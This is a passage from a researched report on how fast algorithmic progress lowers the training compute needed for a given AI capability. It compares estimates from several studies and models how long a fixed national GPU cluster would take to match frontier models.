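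Shah also objected that recent developers train their models more deliberately for the tests, and that test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as limitations. Ho and colleagues had looked for such an effect by comparing recent benchmarks that developers advertise with recent ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised tests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it corresponds to a factor of about two in compute at k = 0.168. A factor of two would matter for an estimate of 3×, but it can't explain most of a 16-fold yearly fall.

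For a national cluster, the most serious objection is that newer models often use more computation at run time. Many are reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This raises their scores but isn't counted in training compute. The newer of the two Qwen models wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the test cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, an increase of about the same factor as the 11-fold fall in training compute. Run-time computation doesn't explain the whole gain, however, because the two base models perform almost equally well on standard tests before any training in reasoning.

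Scher thinks run-time compute matters little, since the cost of a single task is usually small even after such an increase. He cites a study in which an AI system wrote working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah replied that costs do matter for tasks at the edge of what is worth paying for today. Who is right depends on the use. A state can ignore the cost of a few hundred difficult analyses, but not of serving its whole civil service from the cluster, because chips that are running one model are not available to train the next.

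Shah and Scher narrowed their disagreement. Shah agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up, and Scher agreed that nobody should trust the particular numbers his method produces.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah each put a number on the coming year. They took DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, with an index score of 65.9 and an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP of training compute. Each forecast the least compute with which anyone would reach a score of 65 a year later:

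| | Forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9e23 | 1.9e22–1.9e24 | 20× |
| Shah | 3e23 | 6e22–1e24 | 13× |

On the 10,000-chip example cluster, the original run would take 11 days. Scher's forecast would cut that to 13 hours, and Shah's to 21 hours. Shah expected real catch-up to be slower than his forecast because he thought the index would overstate it.

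Both forecasts were due to resolve on 29 September 2026, but neither seems to have been publicly resolved. Finding small models that now score 65 would not settle them, because Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests over time, as Scher expected, and a 65 on a later version may not represent the same ability. A fair check would score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and smaller models on the same version of the index and estimate the smaller models' training compute. The check would be worth doing because a fall of only 3× would put the lowest training compute at about 1.3e24 FLOP, above Shah's interval but inside Scher's.

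### What all developers share and what some keep

The studies so far treat progress as field-wide. A national team needs to know how much of that progress it can get from outside and how much is held by particular companies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to separate the two. They collected training compute and MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They left out reasoning models because nobody publishes the compute those models use at run time.

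Their regression explains the log-odds of a model's score, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score after a correction for guessing. It has a term for training compute, one for the period of release, one for the developer and a remainder for the individual model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scores 0.69 higher than one from the first (October 2022 to September 2023) with the same compute and developer. Better shared methods were therefore worth

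10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

times the compute. This 7.5× covers the whole window and is not a yearly rate. The midpoints of the two periods lie about 20 months apart, so it works out to roughly 3.5× a year.

Even that conversion suggests a smoother trend than the data show. The coefficient is already 0.70 in the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, so on these numbers the whole shared gain had come by then. Among the ten major developers, the gain to the last period is only about 2.2× and is not distinguishable from no gain. The sample of 809 also contains less independent information than its size suggests, because many of the models are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, with 770 of them derived from 211 bases.

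The differences between developers are much larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft and NVIDIA get about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers do, and that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much. Models from the same developer can also differ widely, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The study's "secret sauce" includes good datasets and stronger teacher models, so a high factor does not necessarily imply secret algorithms. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which learn largely from synthetic text.

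Mertens and colleagues, like Scher, follow the smallest model that reaches a fixed score. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 (10^23.1 FLOP) to NVIDIA's Minitron 4B (10^21.4 FLOP). With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. A model first passed 15% in January 2023, so these falls took at most 26 months. That is a fall of at least 6× a year among major developers and about 60× a year with small developers included. The 60× figure happens to match Scher's weighted mean and calls for the same caution, because it depends on the single model that reached 15% with the least compute, and 15% is far below GPT-4.5's 85%.

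Shared progress and developer-specific advantages contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall in training-compute requirements. A state with an ordinary team could expect to benefit from the shared progress, but it would have to build the other advantages itself or hire people who can provide them.

For the best models, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to the amount of training compute. This result relies on an outside guess that training GPT-4.5 took about 4e27 FLOP, eight times Epoch's figure for Grok 4, but the pattern holds when they exclude models whose compute was guessed this way.

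Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt the fastest rates in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score a developer can reach with a given pretraining budget and the post-training methods of the day. They fitted a boundary near the top of older models' scores at each level of compute, then tested it on newer models. The old boundary still described the new models on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but in mathematics the boundary kept moving up.

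If the boundary stays put, the compute needed for a given score is hardly falling. This seems to contradict Scher's result because the two studies look at different models. Scher's lines follow the model that reached each score with the least compute, while Zhang and colleagues track what strong models in general achieve, so a few exceptional small models can move his lines without moving their boundary. A national team on its first large run is more likely to end up near the boundary than to set a record for low compute.

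### How distilled models change the measured rate

Distilled models complicate all of these rates because their FLOP figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher took 1e25 FLOP to train and a student reaches the same score with 1e24. A study that tracks the model with the lowest training compute would record a tenfold fall, but a state that had to train both models would need 1.1e25 FLOP, more than the teacher alone required. The measured rate, though correct for anyone with access to the teacher, is much too high for anyone else.

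DistilBERT, an early distilled model that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Minitron 4B, the endpoint of the 50-fold fall, is also distilled. NVIDIA made it by removing parts of one of its larger models and training what remained on the larger model's outputs.

The evidence for current models is patchier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, examines the smaller Qwen2.5 models into which DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than other models with the same score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they needed orders of magnitude less. The large difference between the two tests suggests that part of the gain is limited to certain skills. Olmo 3, an open model whose training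 included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but less than ten.

Distillation also stops working when the student model is too small. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. Its students score 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

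Including distilled models lowered the estimate from Ho and colleagues' main method from 6× to about 5× a year, although one would expect it to raise every estimate. The likely reason is that this method uses models on the capability frontier, where small distilled models rarely appear. Including them also added a fourth model family, Qwen2.5, and changed the estimate of k. Separating distilled models from the rest is unreliable because developers often do not say whether they used distillation. Scher did not try to exclude distilled models. He argues that developers will use existing models to train new ones by default, so a realistic catch-up rate should include the effect of doing so.

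Whether a national team can count on distillation depends on where the teacher model comes from. An open-weight teacher is dependable because nobody can withdraw the weights once the team has downloaded them, and the team can generate as much training text as it wants on its own cluster. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8e20 FLOP, or three minutes on the example cluster. Training the base model on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5 was, would take ten days. The team can avoid this step by starting from an open base model.

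A closed teacher model is less reliable because the team has to buy its outputs from the developer, which can refuse to sell them. Anthropic has publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies could limit their strongest models to internal use or selected customers. A state under sanctions, or one whose plans worry the supplier, should assume that it will lose access when it most needs it.

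With either kind of teacher, distillation mostly helps a team's model approach the teacher's abilities. Strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, and the team would have to build this itself.

### Falling prices as a cross-check

Prices are easier to observe than training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5× to 10× a year. To estimate how much of this comes from better algorithms, they look only at open models, which removes the effect of competition on profit margins, and divide by the fall in hardware prices. This leaves 3× a year, the figure that Byrnes cites. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites raw price falls of 9× to 900× a year, depending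 on the test and the score.

These prices do not measure training compute, and a developer can lower them by training a small model for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute yields a tenfold saving at run time. The price of an ability could therefore fall in a year when its training requirement rose. Scher treats the price data as mild evidence against rates as high as 20× to 60×, and they can't support a much stronger conclusion.

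### Choosing a rate

Publications from 2026 cite very different numbers from these studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that efficiency improves 2–6× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses 3× to 60×. The ends of that range come from the text-prediction study and Scher's weighted mean, which measure different things. As of September 2026, the newest estimate of the rate in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, is Ho's best guess of 10×.

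Ho's survey for Epoch AI also includes an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3× a year (2–40×). Ho also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute but does far worse on MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. From this, Ho estimates a rate of 2× to 5× a year. The comparison covers a longer period than most of Scher's lines and gives a much slower rate.

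For a state that trains from scratch with widely known methods, 3× to 6× a year is a reasonable planning range. The shared progress in Mertens and colleagues and the family-based estimate both fall within it. A state with a strong open-weight teacher and a skilled team could plausibly see 10× to 20× on the abilities that benchmarks cover. The 60× figure describes the best small model anyone in the world made, so it is not a reasonable basis for a single team's plans.

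In the table, the yearly rates for Mertens and colleagues are converted from totals over their sample window, and the halving times are calculated from the yearly rates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time (months) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-prediction study of 2024 | 3× | 8 | Pretraining compute for a given prediction loss, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, k from model families | 6× (1–50×) | 4.6 | Gains of frontier models that compute does not explain, without distilled models |
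| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | 10× (2–400×) | 3.6 | Least compute within a band of capability |
| MIRI (Scher), median | 16× | 3.0 | Least compute for a given index score, distilled models included |
| MIRI (Scher), weighted mean | 57× | 2.1 | The same, with one extreme score level pulling it up |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.5× | 6.6 | Gains common to all developers, without reasoning models |
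| Mertens and colleagues, major developers | at least 6× | at most 4.6 | Least compute for a low fixed score |
| Mertens and colleagues, all developers | at least 60× | at most 2.0 | The same, with small developers included |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3× | 7.6 | Price of running open models at a given score, after hardware |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× (2–50×) | 3.6 | Personal judgement, counting all training compute and better data |

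## Controlled experiments on where the savings come from

The models compared in historical records and benchmark scores all differ in methods, data and budget. An experimenter can instead train the same small model with and without one new method and measure how much compute each version needs. Such experiments from 2025 and 2026 found far smaller savings than those estimated from the records, at least in small training runs. The leading explanation is that a few methods save more compute in larger runs. If so, no single yearly rate of savings applies to clusters of every size.

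### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Studies usually report compute-equivalent gain as a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach's group at MIT treats it as a function f of compute. If the old method reaches some loss with C FLOP, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). A method with f(C) = 2 everywhere halves the compute needed for both a student's experiment and a frontier run. If f rises with C, the method is scale-dependent, and a test at 1e17 FLOP does not show how large the gain is at 1e25 FLOP.

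The group's main case is the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent design that reads text one token at a time, while a transformer processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel during training. The group took 1.9 as the irreducible loss and found that the rest fell as a power of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C FLOP. The transformer's gain grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

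Benchmark-based estimates could hide such an effect. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues assume that better methods add the same amount of capability at every compute budget. In an appendix, they consider the alternative, that better methods make capability rise more steeply with compute, but they leave testing it to future work. If the alternative is right, their estimate of 6× a year is too high for some budgets and too low for others.

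### A modern transformer, taken apart

The MIT group first changed one component at a time in a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most changes reduced that compute by a factor of less than 2. Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark each token's position, reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%.

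These gains do not multiply. Their product, including the gain from switching away from LSTMs, implies that the modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. The group suspects that the parts of a modern model work better together, so swapping out one part alone overstates its contribution. Multiplying the savings claimed in separate papers will probably give too high a total.

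The group then trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. The LSTMs needed 7.9× as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29× as much to reach 4.4. Even the 29× figure seems to involve some extrapolation. The largest LSTM, with 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, used about 1e17 FLOP, but on the fitted curve an LSTM needs nearly 1e18 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4.

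The other scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with their Chinchilla model that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in small runs but diverge in large ones.

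To compare these results with history, the MIT group extrapolated them to 1.3e22 FLOP, its trend value for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

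The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The true share may be higher, because the group used a flat 2× gain from the literature for mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only a few of a model's sub-networks for each token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which covers more than 300 trained models, finds a gain of over 7× for a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters. That gain also grows with compute, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

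At small scale, the group's 7.9× saving rises to about 76× with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers. That is about 1.5× a year over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, compared with about 2.5× a year for the 22,000× saving estimated from historical records.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The final experiments took three days on eight older NVIDIA chips. The largest transformer used roughly 2e17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the result. With the losses at 1e16 FLOP held fixed, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×. The historical 22,000× lies inside that range, so the experiments do not refute it.

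The transformer's slope is better supported than the LSTM's because it agrees with a larger study by another group. Hardly anyone has studied how LSTMs scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. The total also depends on the version of the paper. Forethought cites 21,400× from the first version, which covers 2017 to 2025. The revised total is lower, partly because it stops at 2023. The share of the improvement from scale-independent innovations barely changed between versions. MIT FutureTech's own summary of the first version, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, puts that share at less than 10%.

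Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the extrapolation heroic and suspects that better data explains much of the savings that the experiments don't account for. He points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that scale-dependent methods can't explain this improvement.

Patel and Han (2026) tested data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 1e19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 1e19 FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0× compute saving and the newest recipe gave 3.7×. Together they gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Here too, the combined saving is well below the product of the separate savings, which is 44×.

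A national run of 1e25 FLOP would be a million times larger than these, and Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less in large models. Poor text does less harm to a large model, which has more capacity to absorb it. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a long run has to repeat it many times. A state should therefore not count on a 12-fold saving from copying the best public dataset. However, small tests also miss much of the value of newer model recipes, which comes from keeping large runs stable.

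### Methods that fail in small models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt until the training run is large. It puts the transformer (20–50×) and mixture-of-experts (7–11×) in the compute-dependent group. Both estimates come from published comparisons and exceed the paper's 1.7× estimate for rotary encoding or layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal values in a steady range.

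They also trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. The table shows the gain from each change, where a value below 1 means that it wasted compute:

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
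| The last three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others. The first two changes simplify it, and both clearly hurt the smaller model but barely affected the larger one. This fits the definition of a compute-dependent method, but neither change produced a gain at these sizes, so the evidence for large benefits still comes from the published comparisons.

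The results fit the other category less well, because the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. The decline may have occurred because Sanderson and colleagues stopped all runs after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size model needs to converge. But if it continued at larger sizes, these methods would help little in a national run. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 3.65×, close to the measured 3.48×, so the large shortfall that the MIT group found does not always occur.

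Their real-world case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links between chips. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many, and performed no better. On the 10,000-chip example cluster, the DeepSeek run would take under 12 days and the Llama run more than four months. At 40% of 16-bit peak speed, DeepSeek's chip-hours correspond to about 4e24 FLOP. This conversion is rough because DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic at lower precision. The chip-hours also exclude earlier experiments.

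DeepSeek's results show that compute-dependent methods can be effective at this scale. The company used mixture-of-experts and a new form of attention, and it got near-frontier results from a run that would use about an eighth of the example cluster's 90-day budget. The 11-fold difference does not isolate the effect of any method, however, because the two companies used different data and chips, and Llama 3.1 was, as Shah argued, an easy model to match.

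### What the results mean at 1e25 FLOP

The MIT group concludes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small developers have. It estimates that at 1e16 FLOP, algorithmic progress over about a decade may have been worth only 20×, less than the 32× it attributes to Moore's law over ten years.

A state that can spend 1e25 FLOP is not a small developer in this sense. Its run would be eight orders of magnitude larger than the group's largest LSTM run and 50 times smaller than the run behind Grok 4. On the fitted slopes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 1,300 times greater at 1e25 FLOP than at 1e17, and only four to five times greater again at Grok 4's scale. The exact numbers are unreliable so far outside the data, but if the slopes are roughly right, a national run gets most of the benefit of a frontier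 run.

The gain from the Chinchilla rule, for example, can be calculated from a formula. Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with 1e25 FLOP would train a model of about 6.4 trillion parameters on only 260 billion tokens. Under Chinchilla's rule, reaching the same loss takes about 2.1e23 FLOP, or about 47 times less compute. A laboratory using 1e20 FLOP would have reduced its compute by a factor of only about 1.2. A state that already had a large cluster in 2020 would therefore have gained far more from the 2022 paper than a university would.

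A fixed cluster gets such a gain only once. A developer who adopts transformers and then increases compute 4.1× a year, as developers of notable models have done, gains another 63% a year relative to LSTMs without any new invention, but makes no progress relative to ordinary transformers. Byrnes suspects that this effect is present in the historical records.

Forethought used the first version of the MIT results to estimate the size of this effect. If compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 13 months instead of about every seven, as it did with growing compute. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so a cluster that already used them would have seen much slower progress. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for 1e25 FLOP, where the Chinchilla rule and mixture-of-experts would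 both contribute more.

Mertens and colleagues report the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier. This is compatible with the MIT group's seemingly opposite result, because the record-setting small models in the Mertens data owe much to better training text and stronger teacher models, which the MIT group did not test. A national cluster can use these advantages, which favour small models, as well as the architectural ones, which favour large runs.

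Reinforcement learning may also need a minimum scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before a developer can reward its successes. Forethought thinks this is likely but finds no conclusive evidence for it. The minimum can't be far above DeepSeek's budget, because DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3.

A greater risk for the fixed cluster is that future methods will help only in training runs well above its compute budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a reason to think this is avoidable. Past methods may favour large runs because developers expected their compute budgets to grow and looked for methods suited to larger runs. Researchers with a lasting limit on compute might find methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. This is plausible, but no one has yet shown how much such a search would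 yield.

### Inventing methods or importing them

A state could develop new methods itself if the experiments behind them require little enough compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4e19 FLOP on eight chips, which the example cluster could deliver in ten seconds. FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of memory, took 6.2e20 FLOP, or under three minutes on the cluster. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute because they perform the same arithmetic more efficiently, though some of these need many chips to test.

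Barnett asks how many of the 36 algorithmic advances that researchers made could still have been developed under a compute cap. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that rival states probably already have enough hardware to make such progress despite American export controls.

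This count is more optimistic than the evidence justifies. It includes only successful, published experiments and omits most of the later work of proving a method at scale. It also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. It excludes closed developers, who may depend on experiments that use more compute. Some bias runs the other way, because researchers with less compute would stop unpromising experiments earlier and run smaller ones.

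Josephson (2025), a co-author of the Sanderson study, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable methods need a great deal of compute to find and validate, so hardware controls slow a rival down. Tom Davidson, another researcher on AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

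This dispute matters less than it seems for a state with 10,000 chips, because its cluster could run a hundred experiments at once on a hundred chips each. Scale-dependent methods are also not always hard to discover. The transformer, for example, already beat its rivals on eight chips. Sparse attention would have been easier to miss, because it seems like a bad choice in a small enough model.

However, inventing new methods is taking more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, Barnett finds that the amount grew 2.5× a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take 1e24 FLOP by 2028, which the example cluster could supply in about three days. At that growth rate, the median innovation would use the cluster's entire 90-day compute budget by about the end of 2031, with nothing left for training a model. A fixed cluster can therefore do competitive research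 on methods for some years, but probably not indefinitely.

A state can import most of the methods it needs. Barnett lists 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five itself. That share is probably too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. A strong team short of chips thus took at least two-thirds of its listed methods from others. Published methods are free to copy, but Mertens and colleagues warn that proprietary ones may spread more slowly than people often assume.

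Imported methods also need testing at the scale of the planned run. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says many improvements look good at small scale but stop working at large scale. A national team that spends its whole budget on one run, without running medium-sized trials first, could lose more to a method that fails at scale than it gained from a year of better algorithms.

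## Models of how a falling compute requirement affects a fixed cluster

Forecasting what a particular cluster can train requires the yearly rate at which compute requirements fall, plus assumptions about who gets the better methods and who buys more chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts with the simplest assumptions, that everyone gets the methods and nobody spends more.

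### The access effect and the performance effect

In one model, hardware prices determine how much compute a developer's investment buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance that compute yields. The owner of a fixed cluster has already bought its chips, so of these two factors, only algorithmic efficiency can still improve its results.

Better methods raise the whole curve of performance against compute, so a given level of performance takes less compute (the access effect) and a given amount of compute yields more performance (the performance effect).

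Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a secondary actor with a moderate budget and an individual. If a capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, the large investor will reach that level first as the curve rises, followed by the secondary actor and then the individual. The order can't change, because all three are on the same curve and more compute always gives more performance. By the time the secondary actor reaches that level, the large investor's models already perform better. A national cluster of 10,000 chips is a secondary actor in this example.

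Performance here means a technical measure such as prediction loss, which improves smoothly. Capabilities can appear more abruptly, so a small rise in performance may give the largest developer a capability that nobody else has. Heim and Pilz call the time until others can reproduce it a critical period.

The result assumes that investment stays constant, that everyone has equal access to efficiency gains, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions holds well. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers, which widens their lead. Secrecy also widens it. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders had to wait for leaks, parallel discoveries or staff who changed employers. But open weights, paid access and theft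 can give a small actor a model it could never have trained.

The fixed order also fails for specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 1e20 FLOP to train according to Pilz and colleagues, a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3. The example cluster delivers that in 25 seconds. In a field like this, a national team with the right data and scientists could be the first to reach a new capability.

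### How long the example cluster has to wait

For general models, the wait follows from the size of the gap and the catch-up rate:

years = ln(compute of the target model / run budget) / ln(yearly factor)

The example cluster's run budget is 3.1e25 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP to train, so the requirement has to fall 16-fold before the cluster can train an equivalent model. The table also covers Claude Mythos, using the informal guess of 1e27 FLOP, and GPT-5, which used around a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

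| Yearly fall in compute | Years to match Grok 4 (16-fold gap) | Years to match Claude Mythos (32-fold) | Years to match GPT-5 (3.2-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 6× | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 20× | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 60× | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Each wait is the time from a model's release to the day the cluster could start a matching training run, which would take another 90 days. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the cluster could start in early 2028 if the compute requirement falls 3× a year, or in early 2027 if it falls 6×. At 20× or 60×, it could have started in the first half of 2026. Those two rates assume a strong teacher model or a record-setting small model, so a state training from scratch should plan on the slower rates in the upper rows.

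The GPT-5 column shows how much the wait depends on the starting model. At 3× a year, the wait is 1.1 years if a planner starts from GPT-5's compute and 2.5 years from Grok 4's, though the two models have much the same ability. The yearly rate would have to rise from 3× to about 13× to shorten the Grok 4 wait by as much. A state should therefore look for the most efficiently trained model at the level of ability it wants before it worries about the exact rate.

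### Falling behind while improving

The same cluster compares much less favorably with the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5× a year. In the table below, effective compute means the cluster's actual FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gains since Grok 4.

| Years after Grok 4 | Frontier run (FLOP) | Cluster's budget as a share of it | Cluster's effective compute at 3× a year | At 6× a year |
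|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5e26 | 1/16 | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 2.5e27 | 1/80 | 3× | 6× |
| 2 | 1.25e28 | 1/400 | 9× | 36× |
| 3 | 6.3e28 | 1/2,000 | 27× | 216× |

Over two years, better methods raise the cluster's effective compute 9-fold or 36-fold, but its share of frontier compute falls 25-fold. Better methods don't raise that share, because frontier developers have them too. The developers' effective compute rises 225-fold or 900-fold in that time.

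The 5× annual growth rate may be somewhat high. The guess for Claude Mythos is below the 5× line, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately conservative estimate that the frontier's effective compute, which includes improvements in methods, grows 10× a year. If that is right and methods improve 3× a year, the gap in effective compute would widen 11-fold in two years instead of 25-fold.

The lag can also be expressed in time. Suppose that t years after Grok 4 the cluster can match the frontier model of s years after Grok 4. That model used 16 × 5^s times the cluster's budget, and methods have improved for t − s years since, so with a yearly efficiency factor a:

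16 × 5^s = a^(t − s)

Solving for s shows that each calendar year moves the cluster forward by ln a / (ln a + ln 5) years of frontier history, which is about five months at 3×, a little over six at 6×, and less than nine even at 60×. The cluster therefore falls further behind at any rate of efficiency progress as long as frontier compute keeps growing. In mid-2030, five years after Grok 4, the cluster could match the frontier of mid-2026 at 3×, or of spring 2027 at 6×.

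Of the simple model's three assumptions, the one that matters most in practice is that actors use only models they train themselves. A state that downloads open-weight models is not limited to what its own cluster can train. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks trailed the closed ones by only six to seven months.

### What the projection leaves out

Scale dependence probably matters little here, because a 3e25 FLOP run is already large enough to get most of the extra savings that large runs allow.

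Secrecy is harder to allow for. Mertens and colleagues find that the identity of the developer explains 14–34% of the variation in models' scores, depending on the sample, while field-wide progress explains 3–10%. These figures describe variation among existing models, not rates of progress, but they suggest that a team that is not behind on chips can still be years behind on methods.

Post-training and trial runs use the same compute budget as pretraining. If they take up half of it, the pretraining requirement has to halve once more before the run fits. This adds about eight months to the wait if the requirement falls 3× a year, five months at 6× and two at 60×.

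Data should be a smaller obstacle for a fixed cluster than for frontier developers, because a constant compute budget does not require a growing dataset. Pilz and colleagues cite a projection that developers could exhaust high-quality text by 2026 if their datasets kept growing. At roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a common reading of the Chinchilla rule, 3.1e25 FLOP trains a model of 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The cluster's team is more likely to struggle with data quality, since leading developers do not share their best filtered and synthetic data.

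### The argument that small budgets converge

A growing gap in compute need not mean a growing gap in ability. The MIT group that compared LSTMs with transformers argues that the gap in ability will eventually close. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a scaling law with strongly diminishing returns:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the lowest loss any model can reach. In the model, one developer always spends $1,000, while a second starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4× a year) and better algorithms (2.8× a year). The second developer pulls ahead at first. Its loss then gets so close to 1.7 that further spending barely lowers it, while the first developer's loss is still falling towards 1.7. With these numbers, the gap between their losses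 peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero.

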